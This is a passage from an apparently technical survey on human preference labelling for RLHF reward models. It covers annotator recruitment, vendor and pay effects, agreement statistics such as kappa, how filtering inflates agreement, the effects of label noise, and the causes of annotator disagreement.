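It is unclear how much the screening improved consistency. A second group from the same vendors, hired without the test, agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group. But the test was mainly meant to find people who could recognise harmful content, and it may have done that without raising agreement.

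Bai and colleagues at Anthropic let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. They invited US-based MTurk workers with the site's "Masters" qualification and, of the most productive, kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They assumed that good writers would also be good at judging responses.

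Roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data when the team made its selection. These annotators also discussed difficult cases with the researchers on Slack, which made their judgements less independent. When the team later compared labels, annotators and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. That would be a poor result if the annotators were meant to apply the researchers' own judgements at a larger scale. It is harder to interpret if the labels were meant as independent evidence, because the annotators may have contributed views that the researchers lacked or may have been careless.

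Of the 40,476 comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference, 4,918 concern science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), 8,857 concern code, and 8,063 are in languages other than English. Wang and colleagues required annotators to have a relevant degree for STEM tasks, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for the other languages. Annotators of code also considered whether a program had enough explanatory comments and followed established style.

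As in HelpSteer2, annotators rated each of two responses on five criteria and then compared them on a six-step scale without ties. The guidelines put overall helpfulness first, followed by correctness, clarity, length and complexity. If the responses seemed equal, annotators were to mark the shorter one as "slightly better". They were also to weigh errors by severity rather than number. For a question about who won the 2024 European football championship, a response with the right winner but the wrong date and city should rank above one with the wrong winner but both details correct.

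Each annotator also gave a reason of 10 to 50 words, which provides some information that the preference alone does not. About half of the reasons contained words related to correctness (62% for scientific tasks), and 31% contained words related to length. Under the rules, annotators skipped requests for medical, legal or financial advice and requests for unsafe content, so the dataset contains no deliberate comparisons of how a model should handle them.

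Wang and colleagues then kept only the three labels that agreed most for each item. Suppose four annotators give scores of −2, −2, −1 and +3, where negative numbers favour the first response. The team drops the +3, averages the others to −1.7 and rounds to −2, which means the first response is "better". If the closest three labels differ by more than two points, the team discards the item. This filtering removes careless answers, but it also removes the score of a lone annotator who noticed a serious error that everyone else missed. The team calculated the dataset's high reported agreement, a weighted kappa of 0.89, after this filtering.

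Collecting three labels for each of the 40,476 items takes more than 121,000 judgements. A project that collected one label per item, as InstructGPT usually did, could cover three times as many comparisons with the same number of judgements, but its developers couldn't see which comparisons people disagreed on.

### One dataset, two vendors

HelpSteer3 also shows that the choice of vendor may affect the labels. Scale AI managed the annotators for the general, scientific and code tasks, and their combined verdicts cluster around "better" for one response or the other. For the multilingual tasks, which Translated managed, the verdicts cluster around no preference. The written reasons are also shorter for the multilingual tasks, averaging 144 characters, compared with averages of 223 to 247 for the other tasks.

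Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts, while Translated's annotators hedged more often. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection of ChatGPT conversations called ShareGPT, may have been easier, leaving smaller differences between responses. But the code prompts also came from ShareGPT and produced strong verdicts. This weakens the second explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a bug in a program may separate two responses more sharply than a difference in phrasing. A proper test would give both vendors the same items.

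If the vendors did cause the difference, it would also affect training. Training excludes pairs with no overall preference, so the more cautious vendor would contribute fewer pairs. If developers multiply the loss by the strength of preference, a "better" from one vendor would also count twice as much as a "slightly better" from the other, even if both vendors' annotators saw the same difference in quality.

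### Pay and working conditions

How developers pay annotators can affect how carefully the annotators work. MTurk pays by the task, while developers can easily pay Upwork workers by the hour. Bai and colleagues had similar numbers of regular workers from each site, but the MTurk workers supplied 80–85% of the comparisons in a typical week because they chose to do more tasks and payment by the task encouraged quicker conversations. The team found it easier to reward very high-quality work on Upwork. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so this evidence about pay is only suggestive.

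When workers are paid by the task, a slow system also cuts their hourly earnings. Annotators told Bai and colleagues when some models took longer to respond, and the team raised the rate. The team aimed to pay well above California's minimum wage and gave bonuses to MTurk workers who ran into technical problems. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* reports paying $12 an hour, about 1.6 times the US federal minimum, and adjusting the payment if the work took longer than expected.

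Most information about annotators' working conditions comes from the organisations that buy or manage the work. The 19 contractors who replied to a survey by Ouyang and colleagues were broadly positive about pay and communication, though some found the work repetitive. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues state that Scale AI sets pay according to skill, project and local living costs, and that Translated's active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage. Translated also limits new sign-ups and matches people with jobs so that they spend less unpaid time looking for work. These descriptions include no hourly rates for the project and no independent evidence from the annotators.

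### Annotators who use chatbots

An annotator in a hurry can paste both responses into a chatbot and copy its choice. The developers then pay for a human label but receive an AI label from an unknown model, with whatever biases that model has. If many annotators use the same chatbot, their agreement may look like independent confirmation.

The newest evidence on how often crowd workers use language models to write their answers comes from *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a language model. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, perhaps because they were better at noticing. These are shares of researchers, not of workers. For workers,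 the paper cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions.

All these figures concern written answers, so they do not measure how many preference labels come from chatbots. Choosing A or B takes less effort than writing a paragraph, which reduces the temptation to cheat, but it also leaves less evidence of cheating. Researchers in the survey most often relied on a typical AI writing style or unusually fast completion to detect chatbot use, and a choice without a written reason has no writing style to check. Requiring a reason gives reviewers some text to examine, but it also gives annotators another task to hand to a chatbot.

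No precaution reliably stops workers from using AI to do the task. The most common ones in the survey were warnings and attention checks, and about a third of the researchers who took precautions disabled copying and pasting. Velutharambath and colleagues point out that a warning may even give workers the idea, and that automatic detectors are too inaccurate to show whether a particular worker used AI. Researchers who reject work on weak evidence may refuse to pay honest people. A few respondents thought that fair pay, meaningful tasks and enough time reduced AI use, but the survey did not test this.

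Whether to ban labelers from using chatbots depends on what the labels are for. Velutharambath and colleagues advise strict limits when a study needs people's own attitudes or experiences, but are more open to chatbot help with factual tasks. In Coyne's terms, help with checking a fact may improve the evidence, but a chatbot's opinion cannot replace a community's views or give a label public authority.

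HelpSteer3's annotators could search the web to check facts but could not use language models, and both vendors took measures to enforce this. *PrivacyAlign* allowed AI help, but only after annotators had recorded their labels, preference and explanation. They then saw an AI-generated list of the information in each response, with no verdict on which was better, and could revise their answers. This order lets people use the AI's analysis to correct oversights after they have formed their own view. The section on dividing the labelling covers Skywork's test of annotation protocols, which is also relevant to whether annotators should have AI help.

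## Measuring how reliable the labels are

A label is reliable if repeated labelling gives the same answer, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Agreement statistics measure only reliability. If every annotator always chose the longer response, they would agree perfectly, but their labels would not measure quality. Low agreement still matters because it limits how well a reward model can perform and how far anyone can trust its test scores. Developers often don't report agreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers that found no agreement figures in most of their methodology sections.

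### Agreement rate and kappa

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two labellers choose the same response. It is easy to understand but flattering, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance if each labeller kept their overall share of As and Bs but assigned them at random. When both labellers choose A half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. An agreement rate of 73% then gives a kappa of 0.23/0.50 = 0.46, which is a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

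Correcting for chance matters most when one answer is much more common. Suppose two annotators each mark 95% of responses as safe and agree on 92% of them. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.16. In preference data, the two choices are usually close to balanced if developers shuffle the order of the responses, but a tie option changes the level of chance agreement. If annotators use all three options equally often, chance agreement falls to 33%, and the same 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60.

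Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, which wastes information when annotators give grades. Weighted kappa charges more for larger disagreements:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of items to which the first labeller gave grade $i$ and the second gave grade $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. This version, with squared distances, is called quadratic-weighted kappa. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) chose it in *HelpSteer2* because a disagreement between 0 and 4 on their scale is much worse than one between 0 and 1. They compared labellers two at a time because their pool had about 1,000 people, and the same group rarely labelled the same items.

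Weighted kappa penalizes disagreements by the distance between two annotators' ratings, whether or not they chose the same winner. For example, the later HelpSteer preference scale has six steps, which can be numbered from 1 (A is much better) to 6 (B is much better). With quadratic weights, two annotators who answer 3 and 4 get a penalty of 1, although they prefer different responses. Two who answer 4 and 6 get a penalty of 4, although both prefer B. A weighted kappa of 0.8 on graded preferences therefore isn't comparable with a plain kappa of 0.8 on two-way choices.

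### From agreement to accuracy

With some assumptions, an agreement rate also gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Suppose each pair has one right answer, each annotator finds it with probability $q$, and their errors are independent and equally likely whichever response is better. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$p_o = q^2 + (1-q)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2p_o-1}}{2}$$

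For 73% agreement, $q$ is about 84%. Both annotators are right on 70% of pairs and both are wrong on 3%.

A majority vote of three annotators is right when at least two of them are, which has probability $q^3 + 3q^2(1-q)$, or 93%. With five annotators, the probability rises to 97%. The second and third labels on a pair remove more than half of the errors, while the fourth and fifth remove fewer errors at the same cost.

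Label errors also limit how high a reward model can score in testing. A perfect reward model always picks the right response, so it would match a single annotator's label only when that label is right, which is 84% of the time. This limit is higher than the 73% rate at which two annotators agree, because both annotators' errors affect the agreement rate and only one annotator's errors affect the model's score. Tested against majority votes of three annotators, the same model would score 93%.

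The same calculation can estimate a reward model's true accuracy from how often it matches the labels. If the model is right with probability $a$, each label is right with probability $q$, and their errors are independent, the model will match a share $aq + (1-a)(1-q)$ of the labels. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of annotators they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out. Given the 72.6% agreement among these annotators, the two scores imply true accuracies of about 83% and 79%. The first is probably too high, because a reward model also learns the mistakes of the annotators it was trained on.

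Stiennon and colleagues provide a rough test of the assumptions. Their annotators agreed with one another on 72% of comparisons in the training data. On a subset with enough shared comparisons, a single label matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time. The most common of three labels matched it 77% of the time, compared with the 78% that the formulas predict.

### When the assumptions fail

The same agreement rate can come from a different set of pairs. Suppose everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and people split evenly on the other 54%. Two annotators will agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which is again 73%. A majority vote adds nothing here, because each extra vote on an evenly split pair is equally likely to go either way. The best possible reward model would score 73%. If annotators are random draws from one population, a 73% agreement rate allows a ceiling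 anywhere from 73%, as in this example, to 84%, when disagreement is spread evenly across the pairs.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports more disagreement between annotators on complex or ambiguous prompts. In the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues, agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest annotators on the hardest comparisons to 85% for the best annotators on the easiest. Some pairs may also have no right answer, in which case it makes little sense to call one annotator's label an error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute most of the disagreements they examined to differences in taste or in how people read the prompt, which the next section covers.

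Shared errors have the opposite effect, making the formula overstate the annotators' accuracy. If several annotators trust the same impressive but broken web link, they agree but are all wrong. A reward model that learns to make the same mistake can then score above the ceiling. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), which concerns emotion labels, treats a score above the ceiling as a warning sign rather than as superhuman performance. Such a score may mean that the ceiling estimate was too low, that test labels leaked into training, or that the model and the ceiling were measured differently.

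Annotators can also differ in a consistent direction. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to mental health prompts. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that comes from the responses rather than the raters or noise. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. For one quality, Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa for any number of raters, was −0.20, which is worse than chance. The psychiatrists' scores differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Averaging more ratings reduces the effect of independent errors but does not remove a consistent gap like this, and the average may describe a view that none of the three psychiatrists holds.

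### Published agreement rates

The table collects published figures for human labels. The plain kappas are calculated from the agreement rates, assuming a balanced two-way choice. Two of the projects have not been discussed yet. *Safe RLHF* (2023) asked crowd workers about helpfulness and safety separately, and also tried asking for a single combined judgment. MultiPref, which Zhang and colleagues analysed, has labels from four annotators for each of about 10,000 pairs.

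| Source | Who is compared with whom | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | Annotators with researchers, on one model's summaries | 77% ± 2 | 0.54 |
| | Researchers with one another, on the same summaries | 73% ± 4 | 0.46 |
| | Annotators with one another, in the training data | 72% | 0.44 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | Training annotators with one another | 72.6% ± 1.5 | 0.45 |
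| | A second, unscreened group with one another | 77.3% ± 1.3 | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues, Anthropic's first assistant | Annotators with researchers | About 63% | 0.26 |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowd workers with one another, combined verdict | 61.7% | 0.23 |
| | The same comparison, helpfulness only | 69.0% | 0.38 |
| | The same comparison, safety only | 66.5% | 0.33 |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Annotators with one another, unfiltered | – | 0.27 weighted |
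| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 helpfulness ratings | Annotators with one another, first labels | – | 0.47 weighted |
| | Annotators with one another, final dataset | – | 0.79 weighted |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | Annotators with one another, unfiltered | – | 0.49 weighted |
| | Annotators with one another, final dataset | – | 0.88 weighted |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference | Annotators with one another, final dataset | – | 0.89 weighted |

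The pairs behind these figures differed in difficulty, so the figures can't be used to rank annotators. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. Agreement reached about 95% when the researchers discussed the comparisons first, but their judgements were then no longer independent. Stiennon's team also left out comparisons that either person had marked as a tie, which raises the agreement rate if ties are more common on close pairs.

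Some of the gaps are also within the margin of error. Annotators in the summarisation project appear to agree with the researchers more than the researchers agree with one another, but the two ranges overlap. The 63% from Bai and colleagues comes from about 320 comparisons, so its margin of error is roughly five percentage points either way. They suspected the sample was unusually hard, because their reward models were also several points less accurate on it. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did on these comparisons. This is possible even though the model learned from annotators, because training on many people's labels can average out some of their individual mistakes.

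Some of the disagreement seems to come from the question workers are asked. In *Safe RLHF*, agreement was five to seven points lower when workers gave one verdict on both helpfulness and safety than when they judged either quality alone.

### How filtering raises the figure

The highest figures in the table all come from datasets whose developers had already removed disagreements. HelpSteer2-Preference shows the effect most clearly, because Wang and colleagues report weighted kappa at each stage:

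| Stage | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All labels | 0.489 |
| After keeping the three closest labels for each pair and dropping pairs where those three still differ by more than two points | 0.843 |
| After also dropping pairs with no overall preference | 0.878 |

Between the first and last rows, nobody relabelled anything or changed their mind.

Kappa can mislead when it is calculated after such a filter. In an extreme case, five people choose between two responses by tossing coins. Their raw agreement is 50% and their kappa is 0, but at least three of the five labels must match. If the developers keep the three closest labels for every pair, the retained labels always agree and kappa is 1, even though they contain no information about the responses.

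HelpSteer's six-step scale doesn't prevent this. If five annotators pick steps at random, at least three will favour the same response, and any three scores on the same side are within two points of one another, so the two-point rule would never drop a pair. With three random annotators, it would drop 72% of pairs, and the rest would have a weighted kappa of about 0.76. HelpSteer's annotators were clearly not choosing at random, since their raw kappa in HelpSteer2-Preference was 0.489 and the rule removed only 10% of the tasks. A high kappa after filtering is not enough to show that annotators weren't choosing at random.

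HelpSteer3-Preference reports only the figure after filtering, which ranges from 0.857 to 0.897 across the four kinds of task. It credits strict recruitment, quality control and filtering together, but without the raw figure, nobody can tell how much each contributed. The data analysed also include pairs with no overall preference, so the most comparable figure from the earlier dataset is 0.843, not 0.878.

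The rise in agreement on HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings has mixed causes too. Kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 while Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines, which may have improved the labels. In the same stage, they kept only the closest three of up to five ratings, and their vendor removed annotators who often disagreed with others. Dropping responses with a wide spread of ratings then raised kappa to 0.791. By the end, about half of the annotations had been removed. When Zhang and colleagues converted the full set of ratings into preferences, weighted kappa was 0.389.

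Later users of a filtered dataset can mistake the effects of the filter for evidence about the annotators. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested the released HelpSteer3 labels by taking cases where the other annotators agreed and checking whether one annotator's hidden score favoured the same response. It did so 96% of the time when the others' preference was weak and 100% of the time when it was moderate or strong. The 100% follows from the filter, which requires scores to be within two points of each other. If two scores are 2, a third within two points of them cannot favour the other response. The third annotator could favour the other response only when both of the others had answered "slightly better". The paper warns that its result depends on the other annotators agreeing, and that reusing the labels that formed the overall verdict is "not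 an independent check".

Filtering may still be worthwhile if it produces a better reward model, but higher agreement does not guarantee that. Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering the training data generally made their reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels improved the model less than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out, and removing the annotators with the poorest agreement did not help. They did filter the validation set they used to choose between reward models. For each annotator, they kept only labels above a confidence threshold, chosen so that those labels should match the researchers' 80% of the time. This made the validation labels more reliable, but removing uncertain labels probably also made the set easier, so scores on it don't measure how well a reward model handles comparisons where the two responses are close in quality.

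### What wrong labels do to the scores

Some wrong labels will survive any filter. Their simplest effect is to make the reward model less sure of itself. Suppose a share $P$ of annotators would choose A, and a random share $f$ of all labels is then flipped to the other response. The share of labels for A becomes

$$P' = (1-f)P + f(1-P) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2f)\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Every preference moves the same proportion of the way towards 50%. The table shows how the percentage changes for a pair on which 90% of annotators would choose A, and the gap in scores that the Bradley-Terry model would need to reproduce each percentage.

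| Labels flipped | Share of labels for A | Gap in scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

The preferred response in a pair remains the winner until half the labels are flipped, so with unlimited data a reward model would rank every pair correctly even at 40% noise. But noise shrinks the gap between the two responses, which makes it harder to detect with limited data. At 30% noise the signal is 0.4 times its original size, so estimating a preference equally well takes roughly six times as many labels. Smaller gaps also weaken training if the penalty for moving away from the SFT model stays the same, because the policy has less to gain by changing.

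In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested the effect of flipped labels using four public datasets and models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. As they flipped more labels, the models' predicted probabilities clustered around 50%. They describe accuracy as unaffected until 30–40% of labels are flipped, but at 30% their models kept only 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. If a model whose best accuracy was 70% kept 79% of it, its accuracy would fall to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

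Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual choices, can improve as labels get worse, so good calibration doesn't prove that the labels are clean. On UltraFeedback, the average calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 after Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, presumably because the original reward model had been overconfident. As more labels were flipped, the probabilities moved towards 50% faster for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data than for some other datasets. The researchers suggest that its labels were noisier to begin with. This gives later users a rough way to compare datasets that have no agreement figures.

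When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced half the labels with random ones, accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. A random label is right about half the time, so this is comparable to flipping a quarter of the labels. Safety comparisons were least affected, perhaps because the better response is more obvious. Jafari and colleagues, however, cite simulations in which even low levels of random noise badly damaged reward models.

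Random noise is the easiest kind of labeling error to overcome because more labels average it out, but they don't correct a bias that most annotators share. If 70% of annotators choose a fluent but false answer over a correct one, training on more of their labels only makes the reward model score the false answer higher more consistently.

### Checks to run

The cheapest way to measure agreement is to have several people label the same sample of comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison, but drew 10–20% of each annotator's comparisons from a common pool. If three people label 15% of the comparisons and one person labels each of the rest, the total number of labels rises by 30%, whereas it would rise by 200% if three people labeled every comparison. If the agreement rate is near 73%, estimating it with a margin of error of three percentage points takes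 about 840 pairs.

Some items should go back to the same person after a delay. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of personalised responses, had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time, rising to 74% where they had first called it "much better" and falling to 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then tested their models only on the strong preferences. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but repeating comparisons helps to explain why annotators disagree. If people repeat their own choices 95% of the time but agree with one another only 73% of the time, they probably hold stable but different views. If both figures are near 73%, inconsistency alone could explain the disagreement.

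If a dataset has no repeated items, similar prompts can be used instead to check whether annotators are consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked in PRISM and another dataset for similar prompts that the same annotator had scored, and counted score differences of 15 points or more as inconsistent. It found that such differences were routine for the typical annotator, not confined to a few careless ones. Some of the differences may be justified, though, because the prompts were not identical.

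Repeated pairs should sometimes show the two responses in the opposite order. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues could not say whether position influenced the annotators or stronger models had supplied more of the second responses. Showing the same pairs in both orders would have separated these explanations. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were. When pairs were repeated after a delay with the responses reversed, no rating moved by more than one point out of five. If the ratings had changed more, either the delay or the order could have been the cause, so it is safer to reverse only half of the repeats.

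Developers can use items with a known answer to catch annotators who aren't reading. The same study included pairs of identical responses, and in one round 15 of 16 judgements gave them the top score for similarity. Identical responses don't work when annotators must pick a winner, because either choice is arbitrary. Developers can instead plant a clear error in one response, such as the claim that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun. Passing these checks shows that annotators are paying attention, but not that they judge close pairs well.

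Annotators' standards may also shift over a long project. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between an early model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches, and tracked how often annotators preferred each. A steady change would have suggested that standards were shifting, but the rates stayed roughly constant.

Developers should report agreement before and after each filtering step, along with the share of labels and pairs each step removed. They should also say who was compared with whom, whether ties counted, and which version of kappa they used. To estimate a reward model's ceiling, they can split each item's annotators into two groups, as in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, and use one group's labels to calculate the ceiling and the other's to score the model.

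## Why annotators disagree with one another and with themselves

An agreement rate of 73% shows that two annotators chose different responses on about a quarter of the pairs, but not why. The task may have been unclear, or the annotators may have been careless, have different tastes or values, or have no settled preference between the responses. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, a second opinion can correct a careless label but can't settle a difference in taste.

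A single label per pair doesn't reveal the cause. Repeated labels help, because each cause tends to leave a different pattern:

| Cause | If the same person labels the item again | If other people label it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The answer often changes | They disagree with the careless label, even on easy items | Someone gives a high score to a response that only repeats the prompt |
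| Unclear task | The answer usually stays the same | They disagree until the instructions are clearer | "Helpful" means informative to one person and comforting to another |
| Different tastes or values | The answer usually stays the same | They disagree even with clear instructions | One person wants detail and another wants a short answer |
| No settled preference | The answer often changes, especially with new wording | They disagree without a clear pattern | Someone has to score a routine greeting out of 100 |

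### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including labels that HelpSteer2's developers had filtered out. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

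The researchers then examined samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one disagreement can have several causes.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
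| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits on what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One ambiguous prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). In one response, the model described itself as a server. In the other, it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both responses fit a reasonable reading of the prompt, so even more careful annotators might have disagreed about which was better.

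Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes. Their evidence makes this plausible, but the causes are their own interpretations. When three of them labelled the causes of 50 further disagreements from each dataset, they agreed only moderately (kappa 0.58 to 0.59). If annotators disagree about a long and a short response, the reason may be length or some other difference between the responses.

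Other disagreements are milder, with one annotator calling a tie and another choosing a winner. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared the same 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were of this kind. When both chose a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. These annotators may have had similar preferences but differed in how large a gap in quality they needed before naming a winner.

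Ordinary reward models do not show which pairs annotators disagree about. Zhang and colleagues trained one on combined HelpSteer2 ratings and measured the gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair. The average gap was 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 where they agreed on a tie. Where annotators significantly preferred opposite responses, it was 1.34, closer to the gap for an agreed winner than to the gap for a tie. A policy trained on these scores would learn to favour one of the disputed responses almost as strongly as a response that everyone prefers.

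Bradley-Terry models could not identify the pairs that divided annotators, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority choice. The researchers tested whether a small gap between the scores of the two responses marked these pairs. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 with either kind of training. An AI judge did no better on MultiPref, naming a winner in 74% of the pairs that divided annotators and 73% of the pairs on which they agreed.

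### The same items in a different format

Inherently ambiguous items should divide annotators however the question is asked. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested this with 720 items from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Two of 33 graduate students labelled each item, rating the responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, comparing the same responses in pairs. The instructions deliberately left "quality" open to interpretation.

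Overall agreement was similar for ratings and comparisons, but the students disagreed on mostly different items. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' scores were at least three points apart, which happened for about 10% of ratings and 13% of comparisons. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The size of the disagreement in one format was also only weakly correlated with its size in the other, at 0.2.

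Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that ambiguity depends more on the format than on the item. This is hard to establish with only two annotators per item. If annotators are all undecided between two responses, two of them will still choose the same one half the time. The items disputed in one format could therefore differ from those disputed in the other even if all the ambiguity came from the items.

The same two students judged each item in both formats, so a stable difference in taste should have produced a disagreement both times, but this mostly didn't happen. Individual students chose the same option (A, B or no preference) in both formats only 60% of the time, hardly more than the 59% agreement between two different students comparing a pair. However, a student's two answers favoured opposite responses in 12% of cases, compared with 19% for two different students. This suggests that individual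 tastes exist but explain only part of the disagreement.

The disputed items changed even more when language models replaced the human annotators. Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred labels from the probabilities that models of up to 8 billion parameters assigned to the two responses. The items that pairs of models disagreed on had an overlap of less than 0.07 with those that people disagreed on. Combining the students' labels from both formats left agreement on the ambiguous items close to chance.

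### Experts with different standards

Jafari and colleagues found stable differences among the three psychiatrists whose low agreement the previous section reported. The psychiatrists had discussed the scales and practised together for 90 minutes before rating the 360 responses. In interviews afterwards, they described different priorities. The first looked mainly for direct harm, the second asked whether a response would encourage someone to seek help, and the third emphasised the user's cultural context.

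The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether responses made the limits of an AI system clear. The third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5 on this quality, because he or she gave high marks only for an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The first was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The third gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that the first scored 4.

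The psychiatrists disagreed more on some of the most dangerous subjects. Their scores differed from their average by about 0.60 points on responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, compared with 0.46 on responses about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would help, because one expert would have to give up a defensible clinical position. But part of the dispute seems to come from an unclear task. A rule on whether responses must include an explicit reminder would probably have raised agreement, though someone would still have had to choose the rule. The study had only three experts, and each rated every response once, so it can't show how often they would have contradicted themselves.

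A larger study, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), found that people's backgrounds were only weakly linked to how they rated harm. In the study, 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings on average, while more educated, male and liberal people gave lower ones. These and other personal traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27%.

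### Preferences that may not exist

All these explanations assume that annotators have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often may not have one, and that developers should check this before deciding how to combine labels.

The argument draws on two ideas from the social sciences. The first is the non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no real opinion but wants to cooperate or avoid looking ignorant. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. The second is the constructed preference, which people form when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. People make different choices about a treatment when it is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10%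 mortality rate", although the two descriptions are equivalent. People also sometimes choose one option in a direct comparison but rate the other higher, a pattern similar to the conflicts between ratings and rankings that Bansal and colleagues found.

A constructed preference still contains some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on this as a weak preference for A. A non-attitude contains no information, so they would exclude it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that AI systems can shape people's preferences during a conversation, and may therefore help produce the feedback that developers use to train them.

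Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such answers in PRISM, where people scored responses during conversations, and in the harm ratings from PluriHarms. They found inconsistent scores from the same person in 19.9% of similar pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 35.7% in PluriHarms (240 of 673), using the 15-point test described in the previous section.

One study selected 44 pairs of inconsistent ratings from PRISM in which the same person had scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt. It classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement errors and one as a real but unsettled preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive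 the second.

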